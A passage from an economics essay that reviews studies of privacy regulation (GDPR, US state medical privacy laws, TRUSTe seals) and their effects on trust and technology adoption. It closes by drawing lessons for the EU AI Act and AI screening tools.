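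So the argument is plausible, but ITIF's data don't show where the peak is or whether Europe has passed it. McQuinn and Castro used a survey of internet users by Ipsos (2018) to compare trust across countries, and found that people in countries with strict data protection laws trusted the internet no more than people elsewhere. But a survey of internet users leaves out people who stay offline because they don't trust it. Suppose half the people in each of two countries trust the internet, and those people go online first. If 50% of the first country is online and 90% of the second, all users in the first trust the internet but only 56% of users in the second do. ITIF compares Europe with countries such as Nigeria, where far fewer people were online, so this could greatly distort the comparison. Ipsos also finished its interviews in March 2018, before the GDPR applied.

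The survey results don't fit ITIF's own theory well either. According to an ITIF press release (2018), people in countries with limited regulation reported more trust than people in more heavily regulated ones, which, taken at face value, would mean that even basic protection does nothing for trust. Trust probably differs between countries for reasons that have little to do with the law, as it does for AI. McQuinn and Castro acknowledge that they lack the data to settle how trust responds to regulation.

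They also found that internet access, social media and online shopping grew more in the US than in the EU after a European privacy law took effect. But the two regions could have grown at different rates for many other reasons. ITIF adds that Europeans' trust stayed flat from 2009 to 2017 while privacy rules became stricter. However, trust might have fallen without those rules, because the press revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence in 2013.

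Most people without internet access at home, in both Europe and the US, said they didn't need it, lacked the skills or couldn't afford it. Few employees who avoid AI at work give distrust as their reason either. If so few non-users are worried, even a good privacy law can't win over many of them.

### Hospitals and shared patient records

US states provide a better comparison because they are in the same country but have different medical privacy laws. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied whether 2,910 hospitals had adopted electronic medical records. By 2002, about half the states had laws that restricted when hospitals could disclose a patient's information without permission. Such a law could make patients more comfortable with electronic records, but it could also make the records less useful because hospitals can't exchange them as easily.

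In a simple comparison, hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records. But something else, such as a better-educated population, could have led to both the laws and the technology. Miller and Tucker therefore used only the differences in law that they could predict from how much residents valued privacy. They measured this by how many people had signed up to block telemarketing calls and by the state's opposition to a federal identity-card scheme. Economists call such measures instrumental variables. With this method, privacy laws appeared to reduce adoption by about 24%.

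Miller and Tucker also found a likely reason. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption made its neighbours about 7% more likely to adopt, but they found no such effect in states with a law. Electronic records are worth more to a hospital if others nearby can read them, and the laws seem to have removed much of that benefit. Hospitals in states with these laws also paid less attention to whether their software was compatible with their neighbours'. The laws had no clear effect on monitoring software for intensive care, which hospitals don't use to exchange data.

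The 24% figure is uncertain because the estimate behind it is significant only at the 10% level and the method assumes that a taste for privacy affects hospitals' choices only through the law. But patients who block telemarketers may dislike electronic records whatever the law says. If a hospital decided against electronic records because of those patients, the method would count that as an effect of the law. The intensive care comparison can't rule this out, because patients have little reason to object to a monitor whose data nobody shares.

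Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, showed that privacy rules can also improve adoption of health information exchanges, the networks through which separate hospitals and doctors share patients' records. The table shows their results for 2004 to 2009, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Privacy regulation can improve adoption of health information exchanges* (2016).

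| What the state's law contained | Effect on exchanges |
|---|---|
| Incentives, such as funding, and a patient consent rule | 11% net increase in the likelihood of a working exchange |
| Incentives but no privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules but no incentives | Negative |

Both studies found that privacy rules alone held back adoption, so they disagree less than they seem to. The main difference between them is funding. An exchange is expensive to build and can fail if patients object to sharing their records. Funding addresses the expense and a consent rule addresses the objections, so each may achieve little without the other. Exchanges in states with both reported fewer privacy concerns, which suggests that the consent rule reassured people.

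The studies also measured different things. Miller and Tucker looked at software that helps a hospital's staff even if no other hospital can read the records. An exchange only shares records, so patients' objections threaten it more directly. Another possible explanation is that states that passed both incentives and consent rules planned their exchanges more carefully.

*Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange* concludes that healthcare providers who cite legal barriers are probably worried mainly about their economic interests, and that lower costs or larger incentives may increase participation more than removing the legal barriers would. The same may be true of some firms that say in surveys that they avoid AI because of the law.

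### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

The GDPR affected far more products than the state laws did. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

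Janßen and colleagues argue that the new apps that were never released matter more than the existing apps that developers withdrew. Developers know how popular their existing apps are, so they mostly withdraw those with few users. But nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half of all new apps may prevent nearly half of the successful ones.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed. If they could, they would have dropped only their weakest ideas, and the number of hits would hardly have changed. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will reduce total app use by about 31% in the long run.

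Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) raised a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the disappearance of a third of Google's apps. They said Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, about the same as in the period before.

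The objection is weaker for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But the decline began in both stores before the GDPR applied. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or the app market may have been maturing. The GDPR covers any app that processes EU residents' personal data, wherever its developer is based, so unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison.

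Developers' accounts suggest that at least some of the effect was real. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher.

The 31% fall in use is a prediction about a future market with fewer apps. App downloads rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018, according to the University of Oxford researchers. Downloads might have risen faster without the GDPR, but people clearly still wanted apps. Apps launched after the GDPR were also used more on average than earlier ones. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to higher costs, which kept out apps with few expected users. Greater trust in the remaining apps would have had the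 same effect, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Lost visitors and lost records

A privacy law can make usage appear to fall by changing what companies can count. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) covers 1,084 online firms that measure their traffic with Adobe software. After the GDPR, the software recorded 12% fewer page views and 12% less revenue from EU users.

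Some of those users probably still visited but were no longer recorded. Suppose an online shop has 1,000 visitors who spend €10 each. If 120 of them refuse tracking but buy as usual, recorded revenue falls from €10,000 to €8,800, even though actual revenue is unchanged.

To separate the two effects, Goldberg and colleagues relied on the rise in the average value of a recorded visit after the GDPR, which suggests that people who agreed to tracking were better customers than those who refused. They estimated that 0.6% to 11.7% of people refused tracking and that real revenue fell by at least 0.4%. Goldberg explains the results in *Balancing act*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

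The real loss behind the 12% drop could be anywhere from about 0.4%, if 11.7% of revenue went unrecorded, to about 11%, if only 0.6% did. This simple calculation treats people who refused tracking as typical customers. Citing the 12% as a fall in use therefore assumes that almost everyone agreed to tracking.

The real losses came disproportionately from people who would have arrived through display advertising and email, because marketing had become harder. People who never saw an advertisement had not decided that the websites were untrustworthy, so a more reassuring privacy policy wouldn't bring them back.

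*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) looked more closely at people who refuse tracking. After the GDPR, an online travel company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining consumers for longer. Those consumers were also worth more to advertisers on average, which made up for part of the loss.

This can happen because some people protected their privacy before the GDPR by deleting cookies, the small files that identify a browser. Someone who deletes them every week looks like a new customer each time. Once such people can refuse tracking, they disappear from the data, and the remaining customers are easier to recognise and predict. The company has fewer records, but the people who refused tracking may be booking as many hotels as before.

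People also reveal their privacy preferences when they choose whether to refuse tracking. About 10.7% of users refused, according to MIT Sloan, while 81% of Americans in a survey cited by SIEPR felt they lacked control over their personal data. The refusal rate probably understates how much people care, because many websites assumed consent unless visitors objected. Still, the gap is another reason not to treat widespread concern in surveys as a forecast of behaviour.

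None of these studies measured whether the right to refuse tracking made people use websites more. MSI (2023), a marketing research organisation, notes that researchers have studied the GDPR's unintended consequences extensively but have done very little work on its intended ones, such as benefits to consumers. Ansip's claim about trust is therefore largely untested.

Some of the protection also faded quickly. In a companion study of 27,000 websites, Goldberg and two co-authors found that sites shared data with fewer outside companies immediately after the GDPR took effect, but this reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018. Websites in countries with more lenient regulators were more likely to add these companies back and did so sooner. Google's market share rose from 28.8% to 31.9% during the initial change because websites kept the largest partners and dropped smaller ones.

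### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Voluntary seals avoid most of these costs, but they may attract less trustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for spam, unwanted software and other problems. Of the 924 sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

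Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the worst sellers are the most eager to take part. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and requires few changes. A famous shop gains only $2,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. An unknown site that spams its users gains $10,000, because visitors trust it less, so only the spammer buys the seal. If the certifier required applicants to stop sending spam, and this cost the spammer $15,000 in lost income, the spammer would no longer find the seal worth buying.

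A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about one in 590 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with one in 264 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The pattern remained when Edelman accounted for sites' popularity and looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

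TRUSTe's checks were weak. It relied largely on companies' own assessments, and its income came from the companies it certified. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. Edelman estimated that the share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from zero in 1998, when it had 28 members, to 3.4% in January 2006, but he had to assume that sites' behaviour had not changed since they joined.

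TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe mainly checked privacy policies while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful downloads. A site could rewrite its policy, earn the seal and keep sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that ordinary visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

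BBBOnLine, a stricter rival seal, did better, though the evidence is thin. It charged similar fees but examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from the rate among other sites, and that difference could be due to chance. Careful checking apparently limited how many sites it could cover. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

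The TRUSTe seal may have increased demand even though it was a bad sign about the sites that displayed it. One certified company said its registrations had gone up, and Edelman cites research in which online merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. If so, this is a real-world case of a misleading seal that raises sales and leaves buyers worse off. A certifier with lax standards can also stay in business for years because its customers are the sites, not their visitors.

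A graded label backed by laboratory tests should be harder to abuse. Singapore has labelled connected devices, such as cameras and routers, since 2020. Manufacturers declare that their products meet the two lower security levels, while laboratories test products for the two higher ones. No published study appears to have measured whether the higher levels increase sales. Retailers could test this by comparing a device's sales before and after it moves up a level at the same price, and checking whether rival devices' sales changed too.

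### Which lessons apply to AI products

The GDPR's effect on income depends heavily on advertising, which brought in just over two-thirds of app revenue in the years Janßen and colleagues studied. A law that limits targeted advertising raises a developer's costs and cuts its revenue. For a screening tool sold by subscription, the AI Act raises costs but doesn't cut advertising revenue. A free chatbot funded by targeted advertising would be in much the same position as the apps, though because of data protection law rather than the AI Act. Data protection law has already delayed some AI models in Europe.

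Consent pop-ups can distort estimates of demand that rely on tracking users. Researchers who estimate chatbot use from website traffic could easily mistake people who refuse tracking for people who have stopped using chatbots. Sales records don't have this problem, because an employer can't remove itself from a supplier's records by clicking "refuse", so a recorded fall in sales of screening tools would be real.

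The finding about new apps applies better to AI, because it is also hard to predict which AI start-ups will succeed. If compliance costs deter many small suppliers of high-risk systems, some of the products never released would probably have been popular. But the total loss should be smaller than for apps, because the AI Act places few or no duties on most AI products, while the GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data.

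The hospital results apply more to AI products that rely heavily on shared data. Diagnostic software may need scans and records from several hospitals, so a strict privacy rule could make it less useful. An employer's screening tool, by contrast, works about as well whether or not other firms have one. Governments that want both privacy and adoption could combine consent rules with funding, as the more successful states did.

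Any voluntary AI certificate that is easy to get risks adverse selection. The AI Act's CE mark largely avoids this because it is compulsory for new high-risk systems, but suppliers still have some choice over how they describe a product. A supplier with a biased ranking tool has a strong reason to present it as a simple CV organiser, which would be exempt. Researchers could adapt Edelman's test by running the same invented CVs, which differ only in details such as age, through certified and uncertified screening tools. If the certified tools treated applicants no more fairly, employers would have no reason to pay extra for them.
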